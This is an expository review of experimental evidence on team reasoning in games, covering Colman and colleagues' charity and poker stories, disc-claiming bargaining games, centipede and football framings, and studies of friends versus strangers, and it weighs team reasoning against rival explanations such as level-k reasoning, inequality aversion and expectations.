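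Whether team reasoners survive also depends on the form of selection. Noichl and Marx found that everyone's average payoff rises with the number of team reasoners as long as some of the games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, even when individual reasoners can learn. They suggest that individual reasoners will probably win if selection favours people who do better than those they play with, but that team reasoners may do well if people only have to reach some minimum payoff. Suppose that in the running example everyone who averages at least 7 survives. A population of team reasoners then survives with 8 each, while a population of individual reasoners dies out with 6 each. But if the two types mix and meet at random, unconditional team reasoners average at least 7 only if they make up at least seven-eighths of the population, whereas individual reasoners do so if at least a quarter of the people they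 meet are team reasoners.

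## Do people in one-shot dilemmas choose as team reasoning predicts?

Many people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, but several theories besides team reasoning predict that too. A more useful experiment uses a game in which team reasoning predicts a different choice from its rivals. Even then, as Karpus and Gold explain, the experimenter is testing several hypotheses at once. To test whether people reason as a team, she has to assume that this particular game prompts them to do so, that she knows what the team wants, and, since she pays the players in money, that money is what they care about.

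A defender of team reasoning can blame one of the other assumptions if few players choose the predicted action. Even when most players choose it, some may have done so out of kindness, caution or confusion rather than team reasoning. Experimenters can reduce these problems, though not eliminate them, by using games in which the best result for the pair is hard to dispute and selfish reasoning leads to a different action.

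### Charity collections and poker winnings

*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) reports two experiments with the same 81 participants, mostly students at the University of Leicester. In the first, each participant read four short stories and chose one of five options in each. Every option gave one sum to the participant and another to an anonymous partner, who chose from the same list. A participant's total was the sum she gave herself plus the sum her partner gave her.

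In one story, two friends are collecting for charity. The best option for the pair gives the chooser £5 and her partner £6, while the best option for the chooser alone gives her £6 and her partner £4. If both choose the pair's option, each ends up with £11, and if both choose the selfish one, each ends up with £10. If they choose differently, the selfish player gets £12 and the other gets £9. The two options therefore form a Prisoner's Dilemma, since choosing the pair's option costs a player £1 and gives her partner an extra £2, whatever the partner does.

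| Story | Cost of the pair's option to the chooser | Gain to her partner | Chose the pair's option | Chose the selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Collecting for a campaign against genetically modified crops | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

The stories seem to have strongly affected people's choices. More than twice as many people chose the pair's option in the charity collection as in the prize draw, even though it did more good in the prize draw and the players kept the money themselves in every story. We would expect this result from Bacharach's account of frames, because Colman and colleagues wrote the two collecting stories to encourage collective thinking and the other two to encourage individual thinking. But a story about charity might also make people feel generous.

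Sugden (2008), in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, objects that this experiment can't distinguish team reasoning from a "prosocial" concern for both players' payoffs. In every story, moving from the selfish option to the pair's option raises the players' combined payoff by at least £1, whatever the partner does. So anyone who wants a high combined payoff will choose the pair's option, even without thinking about a plan for the pair.

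### Five games without a story

The same people then played five games with no story attached. Each game had three actions, C, D and E, and the experimenters listed the outcomes in pounds. The players made one choice in each game and were to receive cash for one game picked at random. This was Game 1:

| | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D | Player 2 chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
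| **Player 1 chooses D** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| **Player 1 chooses E** | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

(C, C) has the highest total payoff, so a team that maximises the sum or average of the payoffs will choose it. Karpus and Gold think the other proposed goals lead to the same prediction. But Sugden's later test also allows (D, D) and (E, E), because each of these outcomes gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves.

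A selfish player has no reason to choose C, because D weakly dominates it. If her partner chooses C, she gets £9 from D instead of £8, and if her partner chooses D, she gets £7 from D instead of £5. If her partner chooses E, C and D both give her £5. Against a partner who picks at random, C yields £6 on average, D yields £7 and E about £6.67, so a level-1 player chooses D. A level-2 player expects D and replies with E, which pays £9. Players at higher levels also choose E, because it is the best reply to itself. (E, E) is the only Nash equilibrium, and strong Stackelberg reasoning also leads to E.

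The table gives the choices in all five games. In each game, (C, C) is best for the pair and (E, E) is the only equilibrium.

| Game | Selfish level-1 choice | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Sugden's mixture predicts (C, D, E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 53% | 32% | 15% | 53, 43, 3 |
| 2 | E | 57% | 4% | 40% | 53, 3, 43 |
| 3 | C or D | 56% | 40% | 5% | 53, 43, 3 |
| 4 | C | 86% | 6% | 7% | 93, 3, 3 |
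| 5 | E | 54% | 0% | 46% | 53, 3, 43 |

The 86 per cent who chose C in Game 4 are weaker evidence for team reasoning than the 53 per cent who did so in Game 1. Colman and colleagues suggest that C did well in Game 4 because the pair gained £4 by moving from (E, E) to (C, C), but the gain is the same in Game 1, where far fewer people chose C. The games differ in C's expected payoff against a partner who chooses at random. In Game 4, C is the best action against such a partner, so selfish level-1 players choose it alongside any team reasoners.

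Game 5 is in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma. E pays more than C or D whatever the partner does, and nobody chose D, so the players were choosing between cooperating (C) and defecting (E). Mutual cooperation paid each player 8, mutual defection paid each 7, and one-sided defection paid the defector 9 and the cooperator 5. Just over half of the players cooperated, but almost any cooperation rate would have fitted Bacharach's theory. One-sided defection averages 7, the same as mutual defection, so a circumspect team reasoner whose team utility U is the average payoff cooperates even if her partner is very unlikely to identify with the pair.

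Writing in 2008 about the five games in the table, Sugden concluded that some of the players were probably team reasoners while others followed cognitive hierarchy theory. Karpus and Gold report that he proposed a mixture of 50 per cent team reasoners, 40 per cent level-1 players and 10 per cent who choose at random, though they mention it while discussing an experiment from 2014.

The mixture fits those games well, particularly Games 2 and 5. Its largest error is in Game 1, where it predicts too few choices of E. A few level-2 players would explain the difference. In Game 3, C and D are equally good for a level-1 player, so the prediction depends on which one such players choose. The last column gives the prediction if they choose D. If they split evenly between the two, the mixture predicts 73 per cent for C, far more than the 56 per cent who chose it.

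### Other ways to arrive at C

Colman and colleagues also asked the players what they expected their partners to do. Depending on the game, 76 to 88 per cent of those who chose C expected their partner to choose C too. A selfish player with that expectation would have chosen something else. In Game 1, for example, she could have won £9 instead of £8. These players were therefore not simply maximising their own winnings while misjudging their partners. Their expectations also fit both Bacharach's and Sugden's versions of team reasoning.

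This also fits social projection, the theory that people expect others to choose as they do. Suppose a player in Game 1 thinks her partner will match her choice with probability r, whatever she chooses, and is otherwise equally likely to pick either remaining action. She expects 5 + 3r from C, 7 from D and 7 − r from E, so she chooses C if r is above 2/3. Joachim Krueger, who developed the theory, argued in another published comment that individualism is "not so easily dismissed". Knowing whether players who chose D or E also expected a match would help, but Colman and colleagues report these expectations only for players who chose C.

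The psychologist Paul Van Lange claimed in the title of his comment that his model of social motives explains the results "(as) well". *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) describes such models as level-1 reasoning with altered payoffs. A player adds a fixed amount h to her payoff in every outcome where both players get the same, and subtracts h from it in every other outcome. In some versions she also gives weight to her partner's payoff.

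Suppose she weighs the two payoffs equally. In Game 1, her values across her partner's three possible choices add up to 20 + h for C, 21 − h for D and 18 + h for E. She therefore chooses C if h is more than 50p. By the same calculation for the other games, she chooses C in all five whenever h is between 50p and £1.50.

Van Lange therefore had a good case, since half of the players could have been people who care about their partners and like equal results but never think about a plan for the pair. Neither motive alone leads a player to choose C in Game 1. A player with only equal concern for both players chooses D, and one with only a liking for equality chooses D or E. The explanation also doesn't account for the players' expectations, because someone who thinks her partner is choosing at random has no reason to expect him to choose C.

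### Separating four theories at once

The 2014 study by Colman and colleagues used games in which more of the theories make different predictions. In the first of its two experiments, 68 students and employees at Leicester played eight games with three actions per player and four games with four actions per player. Almost all the games were asymmetric, so social projection made no prediction for them. In each four-action game, level-1 reasoning, level-2 reasoning, strong Stackelberg reasoning and team reasoning each predicted a different action. In the second experiment, another 59 people played the same games and versions with 3 added to every payoff.

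| Type of reasoning | Share of choices with three actions | Share of choices with four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 37–46% | 46–50% |
| Strong Stackelberg | 31–36% | 17–19% |
| Team reasoning | 13–20% | 26–27% |

These ranges cover both experiments. With only three actions, two of the four theories always predicted the same action, so the researchers had to estimate how many of the choices matching that prediction to attribute to each theory.

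Team reasoning did much worse here than in 2008. Players chose the team's action barely more than 25 per cent of the time, the rate expected if they had picked one of four actions at random. In the first experiment, six of the smaller games had an action that only team reasoning predicted. Players chose that action about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Sugden's mixture doesn't fit these results, because it predicts that players will choose the team's action more than half the time in the larger games.

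Karpus and Gold suggest that a mix of random and level-1 players could explain many of the choices. That can't be the whole explanation in the larger games of the first experiment, where players chose the level-2 action only 9 per cent of the time. Even if random players made all of those choices, they would account for only 9 of the 27 percentage points for the team's action, leaving 18 unexplained. Some players may well have been looking for the best result for the pair, though we can't tell from the totals how they arrived at it.

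How well the experiment supports team reasoning also depends on how the team's goal is defined. In one of the smaller games, (C, C) gives Player 1 £2 and Player 2 £5 if each point is worth £1, while (A, A) gives them £3 each. Colman and colleagues took (C, C) to be the team's choice because it has the higher total. Karpus and Gold point out that a team seeking the greatest mutual advantage would choose (A, A), which strong Stackelberg reasoning also predicts. Of the 68 players, 15 chose C, 25 A and 28 B. If some of those who chose A were team reasoners seeking mutual advantage, Colman and colleagues counted them as evidence for a rival theory.

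Colman and colleagues asked the players to rate possible reasons for their choices. In the first experiment, players gave the highest rating to avoiding the worst payoff, a rule of thumb that often leads to the same action as level-1 reasoning. Seventy-nine per cent said they had used more than one reason in the same game. Some may have started with one way of thinking and switched when it became difficult, so matching each person to a single theory is probably too simple.

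The researchers think that team reasoning should work well in complicated games, because a player only has to find the highest total in the table. Karpus and Gold suggest instead that complicated games push people towards random choices. The experiment wasn't designed to settle this, and the larger games differed from the smaller ones in more than size. Colman and colleagues cite more favourable evidence from David Butler's 2012 paper *A choice for "me" or for "us"?*, which uses we-reasoning to predict cooperation and coordination in games.

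### Claiming discs on a table

In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) instead look for people who hold back when the selfish choice is to take everything. Although the paper appeared in 2025, they gathered the data alongside an experiment they published in 2013, so the data predate the mixed findings of 2014.

One hundred people at the University of East Anglia played 24 games with an anonymous partner and learned nothing about their partner's choices during the games. In each game, both players saw the same grid, with one player's base on the left, the other's on the right, and two, four or eight discs between them. Each disc had a cash value, and together the discs were worth £10 or £11. The players claimed as many discs as they liked without communicating. A player received a disc's value only if she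 claimed it and her partner did not.

The simplest version has two discs worth £5 each. If each player claims a different disc, each gets £5. If Player 1 claims both and Player 2 claims one, the disc they both claimed is lost, so Player 1 gets £5 from the other and Player 2 gets nothing. If both players claim both discs, neither gets anything. Compared with claiming only one disc, claiming the second as well never leaves Player 1 worse off, and it earns Player 1 another £5 if Player 2 hasn't claimed that disc. The same reasoning holds with more discs, so claiming everything is always weakly dominant. Selfish level-k players above level 0 should therefore claim everything, whatever they think level-0 players do.

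A team reasoner wants exactly one player to claim each disc and wants the shares to be as equal as possible. In half of the games, the obvious way to do this was for each player to claim the discs nearest her own base. In the other half, the discs were equally far from both bases, so there was no obvious way to divide them, but each player could still pick a fair share at random. If each player claims each disc with probability 1/2, the chance that exactly one of them claims it is the highest possible when nothing distinguishes the players.

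Depending on the game, between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything, and more than half did so in only four of the 24 games. Most of the others claimed a fair share (half of the total, or one of the two most equal shares that the discs allowed). Forty-five people claimed a fair share in more than half of their games, and 18 of them never claimed everything. Another 41 people claimed everything in more than half of their games, and 28 of them never claimed a fair share. Random choice explains these results poorly, since people claimed nothing in only five of 2,400 decisions.

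The discs' positions also influenced the players. On average, pairs secured 43 per cent of the available money when the layout suggested a division and 40 per cent when it didn't. The difference is small partly because a player who claims everything ruins the division even if her partner follows it. When the most equal split was uneven and the layout favoured one player, 68 per cent of the fair-share claims by the less favoured players were for the smaller share. Selfishness doesn't explain why a player would accept £5 because the £6 disc is nearer to her partner.

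When two £5 discs were on offer, 49 of the 100 players claimed both, which is hard for Bacharach's theory to explain. Suppose each player plans to claim the nearer disc. A player who deserts this plan and claims both still gets only £5, because her partner has claimed the other disc. Deserting hurts her partner and gains her nothing, so she has no temptation to double-cross. Bacharach thought this temptation was the main thing that keeps players out of the "we" frame, so nearly everyone should have stayed in it, as in Hi-Lo.

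### Could fair-minded individuals do the same?

Isoni and colleagues consider whether a dislike of inequality could explain the fair-share claims. Suppose the discs are worth £8 and £3, and Player 1 expects her partner to claim the £8 disc. If she claims only the £3 disc, she ends up £5 behind. If she claims both, she still gets £3, but her partner gets nothing, so she is £3 ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's theory assumes that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so it predicts that she will claim both. It therefore has trouble explaining why some people willingly took the smaller share of a very unequal division.

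A simpler possibility is that players give some weight to their partner's payoff. Let λ again be the weight that Player 1 puts on her own payoff, with the rest on her partner's, and let q be the chance, as she sees it, that her partner claims a particular disc of value v. Then

claiming the disc is worth λ(1 − q)v

leaving it is worth (1 − λ)qv.

She should leave the disc if q is greater than λ. A player who cares only about the joint surplus has a λ of 1/2, so she leaves any disc that her partner is more likely than not to claim.

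This explains the games with a suggested division surprisingly well. When the two £5 discs were on opposite sides, 49 people claimed both and 51 claimed one, and about 85 per cent of those 51 chose the nearer disc. A player's partner therefore claimed the disc nearer to him about 92 per cent of the time and the disc nearer to her about 57 per cent. A player who correctly expected this would claim only the nearer disc if her λ was between 0.57 and 0.92. She could care four times as much about her own payoff as about her partner's and still claim only that disc.

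When both discs were in the middle, 51 people again claimed just one, and here the explanation fails. The players had no reason to favour one disc, so each partner claimed any given disc about 75 per cent of the time. A player should then claim both discs if her λ is above 0.75 and neither if it is below. Claiming exactly one makes sense only if she is indifferent or thinks her partner prefers a particular disc. A player who wants only to maximise the joint surplus should leave both if her expectations are accurate.

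Inequality aversion doesn't predict choices much better in this layout. A player in Fehr and Schmidt's model who has accurate expectations should claim both discs, because claiming one often leaves her behind a partner who has claimed both. She would claim only one if she strongly disliked being ahead and was confident that her partner wouldn't claim both.

A player who wants the worse-off of the two to get as much as possible would behave just as the 51 did. If she claims both discs, her partner gets nothing, and if she claims neither, she gets nothing herself. Claiming one is the only choice that gives them a chance of £5 each. She wants what a fair-minded team might want but still chooses as an individual, so she is a version of Bacharach's team benefactor. A player who follows a rule of taking half would also claim one disc. The experiment is therefore good evidence against selfishness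 and simple kindness, but it doesn't show that people who took a fair share thought of the two players as a single agent.

### Does any type of person behave like a team reasoner?

Researchers can also watch the same people play many games and identify types of player, rather than ask which theory fits a game. For *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) recruited 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Each person played 13 to 18 rounds, with a new partner and usually new payoffs each time, and earned lottery tickets according to their score.

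Players always got 10 each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector got a, which varied from 5 to 15, and the cooperator got d, which varied from 0 to 10. Depending on a and d, the players faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt, a form of Hawk–Dove, or a Harmony Game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. They cooperated 29 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 80 per cent of the time in the Harmony Games.

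The researchers recorded how often each person cooperated in each kind of game and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar records. It found five groups. The researchers named the groups, and the table gives each group's usual choice.

| Group | Share of players | Harmony Game | Stag Hunt | Hawk–Dove | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Cooperate only if d is at least a | Defect | Defect | Defect |
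| Pessimist | 21% | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Optimist | 20% | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Trustful | 17% | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Undefined | 12% | About half and half | About half and half | About half and half | About half and half |

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues suggest that the Optimists might be team reasoners, because they aim for the outcome that is best for both players. This fits their choices in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they defect even though mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. The researchers also give a simpler description, that Optimists choose the action that could earn them the most without worrying about whether their partner will let them have it. Strong Stackelberg reasoning also leads to their choices in the Harmony Game, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

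A defender of Bacharach could still argue that the Optimists are team reasoners. They cooperate when a is below 10 and defect when it is above 10, which is when a player could gain by double-crossing a cooperator. They might think as "we" until that temptation appears and then switch to "I". But if so, they stop team reasoning in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so they can't help explain why people cooperate there.

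Only the Trustful group cooperates as a committed team reasoner would. If a team ranks outcomes by average payoff, mutual cooperation is best in every Prisoner's Dilemma in the study. However, these games can't distinguish a team reasoner from an individual who cares equally about both players. Both will cooperate even if they expect their partners to defect, because a lone defector always gets more than 10, so one-sided defection averages more than the 5 from mutual defection. The researchers think the Trustful players look much like altruists.

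The boundaries between the groups are also less certain than the table suggests, because each person made only about three choices in each kind of game. That is very little evidence of how any one person reasons. But the same five groups still appeared when the researchers left out up to 55 per cent of the players, so the overall pattern is fairly stable.

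## Does feeling part of a group cause the cooperation?

In Bacharach's theory, something in a situation prompts a player to think of herself and her partner as "we", and thinking this way causes her to cooperate. Experimenters can test this by making some players feel part of a group and comparing their choices with those of other players.

A difference in choices isn't enough to confirm team reasoning. People who feel that they belong together may also like each other more, which lowers λ, the weight each puts on her own payoff, and they may expect more cooperation from each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, higher expectations alone can't produce cooperation, because a selfish player defects whatever she expects. But they can lead someone who likes to return kindness or keep promises to cooperate, and in a coordination game they are enough to make even a selfish player cooperate.

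### Arbitrary groups and group discussion

In 1971 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments on "minimal groups", which experimenters form on trivial grounds, such as which of two paintings people prefer. Members have no shared history, but many later studies found that they still favour one another. The effect on cooperation seems small. *Encouraging cooperation*, a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, found that minimal groups create some solidarity but that its effects are "relatively weak".

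Letting people talk makes a much bigger difference. In an early experiment by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and two colleagues, each member of a group of eight could take $2.50, or take $12 and impose a fine of $1.50 on every member, including herself. Taking the $12 always left a player $8 better off, but if all eight did so, the fines cancelled their winnings. About 75 per cent cooperated when they could talk, compared with 25 per cent when they couldn't.

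Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell spent years trying to explain this. With Linnda Caporael, they argued in *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) that people cooperate even without selfish incentives. *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect*, a table of results from the University of Oregon, appears to come from their experiments. Each player belonged to one of two groups. While considering their options, players believed that cooperating would benefit either their own group or the other one. For some, the money then went to the group they hadn't expected.

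| Group that players thought would benefit | Group that did benefit | Cooperated without discussion | Cooperated after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 37% | 79% |
| Own | Other | 30% | 59% |
| Other | Own | 45% | 32% |
| Other | Other | 20% | 30% |

Discussion raised cooperation by 42 percentage points when the players' own group stood to benefit, but by only 10 when the other group did. If talking simply made people kinder, the two increases should have been about the same, so this supports the idea that discussion creates a "we". The two middle rows are harder to reconcile with that idea. Some players talked in the belief that the other group would benefit, then found that their own would. They had good reason to act for their group, yet only 32 per cent cooperated. Of those who had talked about helping their own group, 59 per cent still cooperated when the money went to the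 other group, although a team reasoner pursuing her own group's good would have kept it.

These players look more like people carrying out a decision they had made together. The table doesn't give the number of participants, so the fall from 45 to 32 per cent might be due to chance, but the 59 per cent is too high to dismiss easily.

Psychologists have mostly explained the discussion effect by either group identity or the promises people make while talking, and later evidence has tended to favour promises. A promise can provide the assurance that Sugden's team reasoner needs, but someone can keep her word without thinking as "we". *Encouraging cooperation* separates the two explanations by giving people an unrelated task to discuss before they play, so that they can't make promises about the game. The discussion still increased cooperation when the task required coordination and had real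 consequences. The researchers attribute this to norms of cooperation that the task brought to mind, rather than to solidarity.

### Wanting more for the group or expecting more from it

Identifying with a group might change what people want. *Cooperating if one's Goals are Collective-Based* (2007) reports that inducing people to identify with their group increased cooperation most among "proselfs", who usually care mainly about their own payoffs, and less among "prosocials", who already give weight to other people's. In a mediation analysis, participants' sense of a collective self accounted for the effect, and their expectations did not. The researchers conclude that people who identify with a group adopt its goals as their own.

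Evidence that group identification changes people's goals supports one part of Bacharach's account, that team reasoners adopt the group's objective. It doesn't show that people also reason as a team, because Bacharach's team benefactor has the same objective but still chooses as an individual.

Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013), in *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, varied what players knew about each other's group membership in a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two levels of cooperation. Suppose Player 1 knows that they both belong to the same group, but Player 2 doesn't. If shared membership just makes Player 1 care more about Player 2, she should still cooperate more. If it works by leading her to expect better treatment, it should have no effect, because Player 2 has no reason to treat her as a fellow member. Shared membership consistently raised cooperation only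 when it was common knowledge.

This is some evidence against the view that people are simply kinder to their own group. It fits team reasoning, because both the simple schema and Sugden's version require each player to have reason to think that the other sees the two of them as a team. But a player who likes to repay kindness would behave the same way without thinking of the pair as a team.

The same design, run with two sets of payoffs, could also test Bacharach's theory against Sugden's. Suppose that learning of the shared membership is enough to make Player 1 identify with the pair, while Player 2, who doesn't know of it, will probably defect. Neither theory's team reasoner should cooperate when the payoffs are 10, 8, 6 and 0. When they are 5, 3, 1 and 0, Bacharach's should cooperate if U is the average payoff, but Sugden's should not, because she still lacks assurance.

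Ciccarone, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, in *The rationale of in-group favoritism*, found that changes in expectations can't account for favouritism towards one's own group, and that a preference for fellow members explains it better. This seems to contradict Guala and colleagues, who also relied on one-sided knowledge. In Ciccarone and colleagues' example, Bob knows that he and Ann belong to the same group, but Ann doesn't. If Bob still favours Ann, his motive can't be to avoid guilt about disappointing what she expects of a fellow member.

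The two studies concern different expectations, however. Guilt depends on what Bob thinks Ann expects from him, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may depend on what he expects her to do. People could have a real preference for their own group and still not cooperate when they doubt that the other person will. So both results can be right, and we can explain both without team reasoning.

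### Giving the players something to aim at

In *Team reasoning—Experimental evidence on cooperation from centipede games* (2018), Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues tried to prompt the "we" frame by drawing attention to a joint goal instead of putting people into groups. In a centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a sum of money, which ends the game, or passing, which lets the sum grow. In their version, Player A can take €8 at the start and leave Player B €2. Each pass doubles the total and gives the other player the chance to take the larger share. After four passes, the game ends with €128 for A and €32 for B.

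Selfish players reason backwards from the last stage. At the fourth stage, B can take €64 or pass and get €32, so she takes. Foreseeing this, A would take €32 at the third stage rather than pass and get €16. The same argument applies at each earlier stage, so A should take €8 immediately. A team that cares about the total, or about its worse-off member, would pass every time.

The researchers changed the presentation without changing the expected payoffs. Each player had at most two chances to pass. In one version, each pass doubled the pair's chance of success, from 5 per cent at the start to 80 per cent at the end. If they succeeded, the player who had stopped the game got €160 and the other got €40. The football version had the same probabilities and prizes, but the players were two wingers who could shoot or pass the ball to each other. At the end of a lecture, 323 students in Passau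 played one version each, and ten pairs received money.

| Version | Participants | Average passes by first player | Average passes by second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary centipede game | 111 | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Shared chance of success | 121 | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| Football | 91 | 1.95 | 1.81 |

In the study's statistical model, the odds of passing more often were a little over three times as high with the shared chance of success as in the ordinary game, and about twenty times as high in the football version. Both versions also raised players' expectations that their partner would pass, but the odds were still about three and twelve times as high after controlling for those expectations. More players in B's position also passed at the last stage in the new versions, even though B has nothing left to predict there.

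A selfish motive could explain part of this. In the ordinary game, B's last choice is between a certain €64 and a certain €32. In the other two versions, it is between a 40 per cent chance of €160 and an 80 per cent chance of €40. Someone who mainly wants to avoid leaving with nothing might pass to get the 80 per cent chance, without caring about the pair. She would do so if €160 were worth less than twice as much to her as €40. Players' descriptions of their own attitude to risk didn't predict their choices, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

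It can't explain why people passed more in the football version than in the plain version with the same probabilities. A social norm is the obvious rival explanation here, since everyone knows that a good player passes to a better-placed teammate. People who played the football version agreed more strongly that individuals should subordinate themselves to the good of the community, but their answers didn't predict how often they passed. That question is also much more general than the norm against hogging the ball. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the joint goal had become more prominent in players' minds. They also didn't measure identification with the pair. Students played different versions depending on where they sat in the lecture hall, so friends sitting together may have played the same one.

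They had already tried the football version in two Bavarian beer gardens during the 2014 World Cup, where 134 people took part around the start of Germany's matches against France and Argentina. At the four stages, 94, 93, 82 and 60 per cent of those who got that far passed. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's well-known laboratory experiment with the ordinary game, the figures were 100, 75, 38 and 27 per cent. The beer gardens had no comparison group playing the ordinary game, so football fans in a good mood might have passed often however the game was described. But people did pass often in the football version outside a lecture hall too.

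### Friends and strangers

In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) used the Inclusion of Other in Self scale to measure how close players felt to their partners. Each player saw a series of pairs of circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping, and chose the pair that best described the relationship.

They also chose a game in which liking the partner shouldn't matter, because both players always win the same amount. The two players see the same set of cards, each worth some points, and win a card's points only if they both pick it. Each player sees the cards in a different random order, so nothing distinguishes two cards with the same number. If the cards are worth 10, 10, 10 and 9, two players who each pick a 10 at random match only a third of the time. A team reasoner therefore chooses the 9, as she would in the version of Hi-Lo with two options worth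 10 and one worth 9, while a player who assumes that her partner picks at random chooses a 10.

In the first experiment, 632 British and American students played online with strangers. The researchers gave half of them almost all the prompts that earlier experimenters had used to encourage thinking as "we". These players counted words such as "we" and "our" in a passage, had a partner of the same nationality and political preference, read instructions that called the other player "your partner", and shared a single roll of a die that could triple both players' winnings. The other half counted words such as "they", read about "the other person" and rolled separately.

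The prompts had no detectable effect on closeness, which averaged 3.28 in the "we" condition and 3.12 in the other, or on choices. Out of ten questions, players made an average of 4.82 choices consistent with team reasoning in the "we" condition and 4.94 in the other. The prompts did make partners seem more similar, which is a difficulty for social projection theory, since greater similarity should lead players to expect matching choices. Players rated closeness only after the games, so the prompts may have worked briefly and worn off. If they wore off before players had finished choosing, the experiment was a weak test of whether feeling part of a group causes cooperation.

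Players who felt closer to their partner made more team-reasoning choices, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.18, which means closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in choices. The correlation fell only to 0.13 when the researchers controlled for perceived similarity.

For the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory at Royal Holloway, half of them invited by a friend. Some played with their friend and others with a stranger, and everyone stood next to their partner before the game began. The researchers left out eight people who turned out to know their supposed stranger. They used statistical clustering to sort the players by their choices across twenty questions.

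| | Playing with a friend | Playing with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Average closeness | 4.53 | 2.20 |
| Average number of team-reasoning choices | 10.04 | 9.63 |
| Correlation between closeness and those choices | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Sorted as team reasoners | 20.6% | 46.4% |
| Sorted as choosing the highest number | 58.8% | 40.0% |
| Sorted as choosing the lowest number or the odd one out | 20.6% | 13.6% |
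| Average winnings | £4.45 | £4.96 |

This time the manipulation more than doubled closeness but did not significantly change the number of team-reasoning choices. If closeness measures identification, that increase should have produced more team reasoning. A defender of the theory can plausibly reply that feeling close to a friend is not the same as seeing the two of you as one agent in this game. But that reply also weakens the positive evidence, because the correlation among strangers relies on the same closeness scale.

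Thom and colleagues suggest that strangers who identified with each other reasoned as a team, while friends tried to predict each other's choices from what they knew about each other. Friends who thought their partner cared more about matching than about high numbers did tend to say the same of themselves, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.34 among strangers. (The paper's summary describes the 0.63 as a correlation with team-reasoning choices, but the results section shows that it is between these two ratings.) If friends were predicting each other, they did it poorly, since players' descriptions of their own approach didn't match what their friends thought it was, and friends won slightly less than strangers did.

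The contrast between friends and strangers is also less secure than the percentages suggest. The correlations of 0.07 and 0.25 come from groups of about a hundred people each, and a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The percentages of team reasoners come from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing the results. They sorted friends and strangers separately, so the label may not mean quite the same thing in both groups. This would help explain why more than twice as many strangers as friends were classed as team reasoners, even though strangers did not make more team-reasoning choices on average. Within each group, the people classed as team reasoners felt no closer to their partners than the others did.

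Another study of closeness points more clearly to expectations. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) adapted the scale to measure the cohesion of whole groups playing "weak-link" games, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution. More cohesive groups were more likely to reach outcomes that were better for everyone, and a preregistered replication found the same. The researchers identify beliefs, rather than concern for others, as a main reason. In these games, even a selfish player wants to contribute more if she expects everyone else to, so cohesion can help without anyone reasoning as a team.

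### Working together before bargaining

People might come to see themselves as a team by doing something together. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* (Xue, Sitzia and Turocy, 2025) tested this with disc-claiming games that Isoni and colleagues designed for their 2013 experiment. The layout of the discs suggests who should take which, and both players get nothing if they claim even one disc in common.

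The 2021 working-paper version, *Bargaining over endowments produced by joint activity*, reports that before each of twelve rounds of bargaining, players had to find a short route around a map, passing through ten boxes. Ninety-six people did this alone, and another 160 did it with the person they were about to bargain with, taking turns to choose the next box. Half of these pairs then read on a screen that the discs had come from the boxes.

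| | Worked alone | Worked together | Worked together, discs came from the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds ending without agreement | 31.9% | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| Claims that included a disc the layout gave to the partner | 22.3% | 14.2% | 14.5% |
| Average joint winnings | £6.90 | £8.00 | £7.76 |
| Average total value of both claims | £10.70 | £10.82 | £10.70 |

The clearest difference is in the claims on the partner's discs. The fall in disagreements is less certain, since a difference of that size could arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Xue and colleagues point out that people who had worked together claimed discs that were less likely to clash, but didn't claim less money, as they would have if they had simply become more generous.

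Expectations could account for this, since even a selfish player does best by following the layout if she expects her partner to follow it. Xue and colleagues reply that players learned nothing about each other's claims until the end, so if working together made them more confident, it must have been because they thought the partner was more likely to see the pair as a team. Confidence based on that belief is close to what Sugden means by assurance. But the players might have drawn a simpler conclusion from the route task, where each had just collected five boxes in turn with a partner who followed the rules. They might have concluded that the partner was sensible and that each person should stick to her own share.

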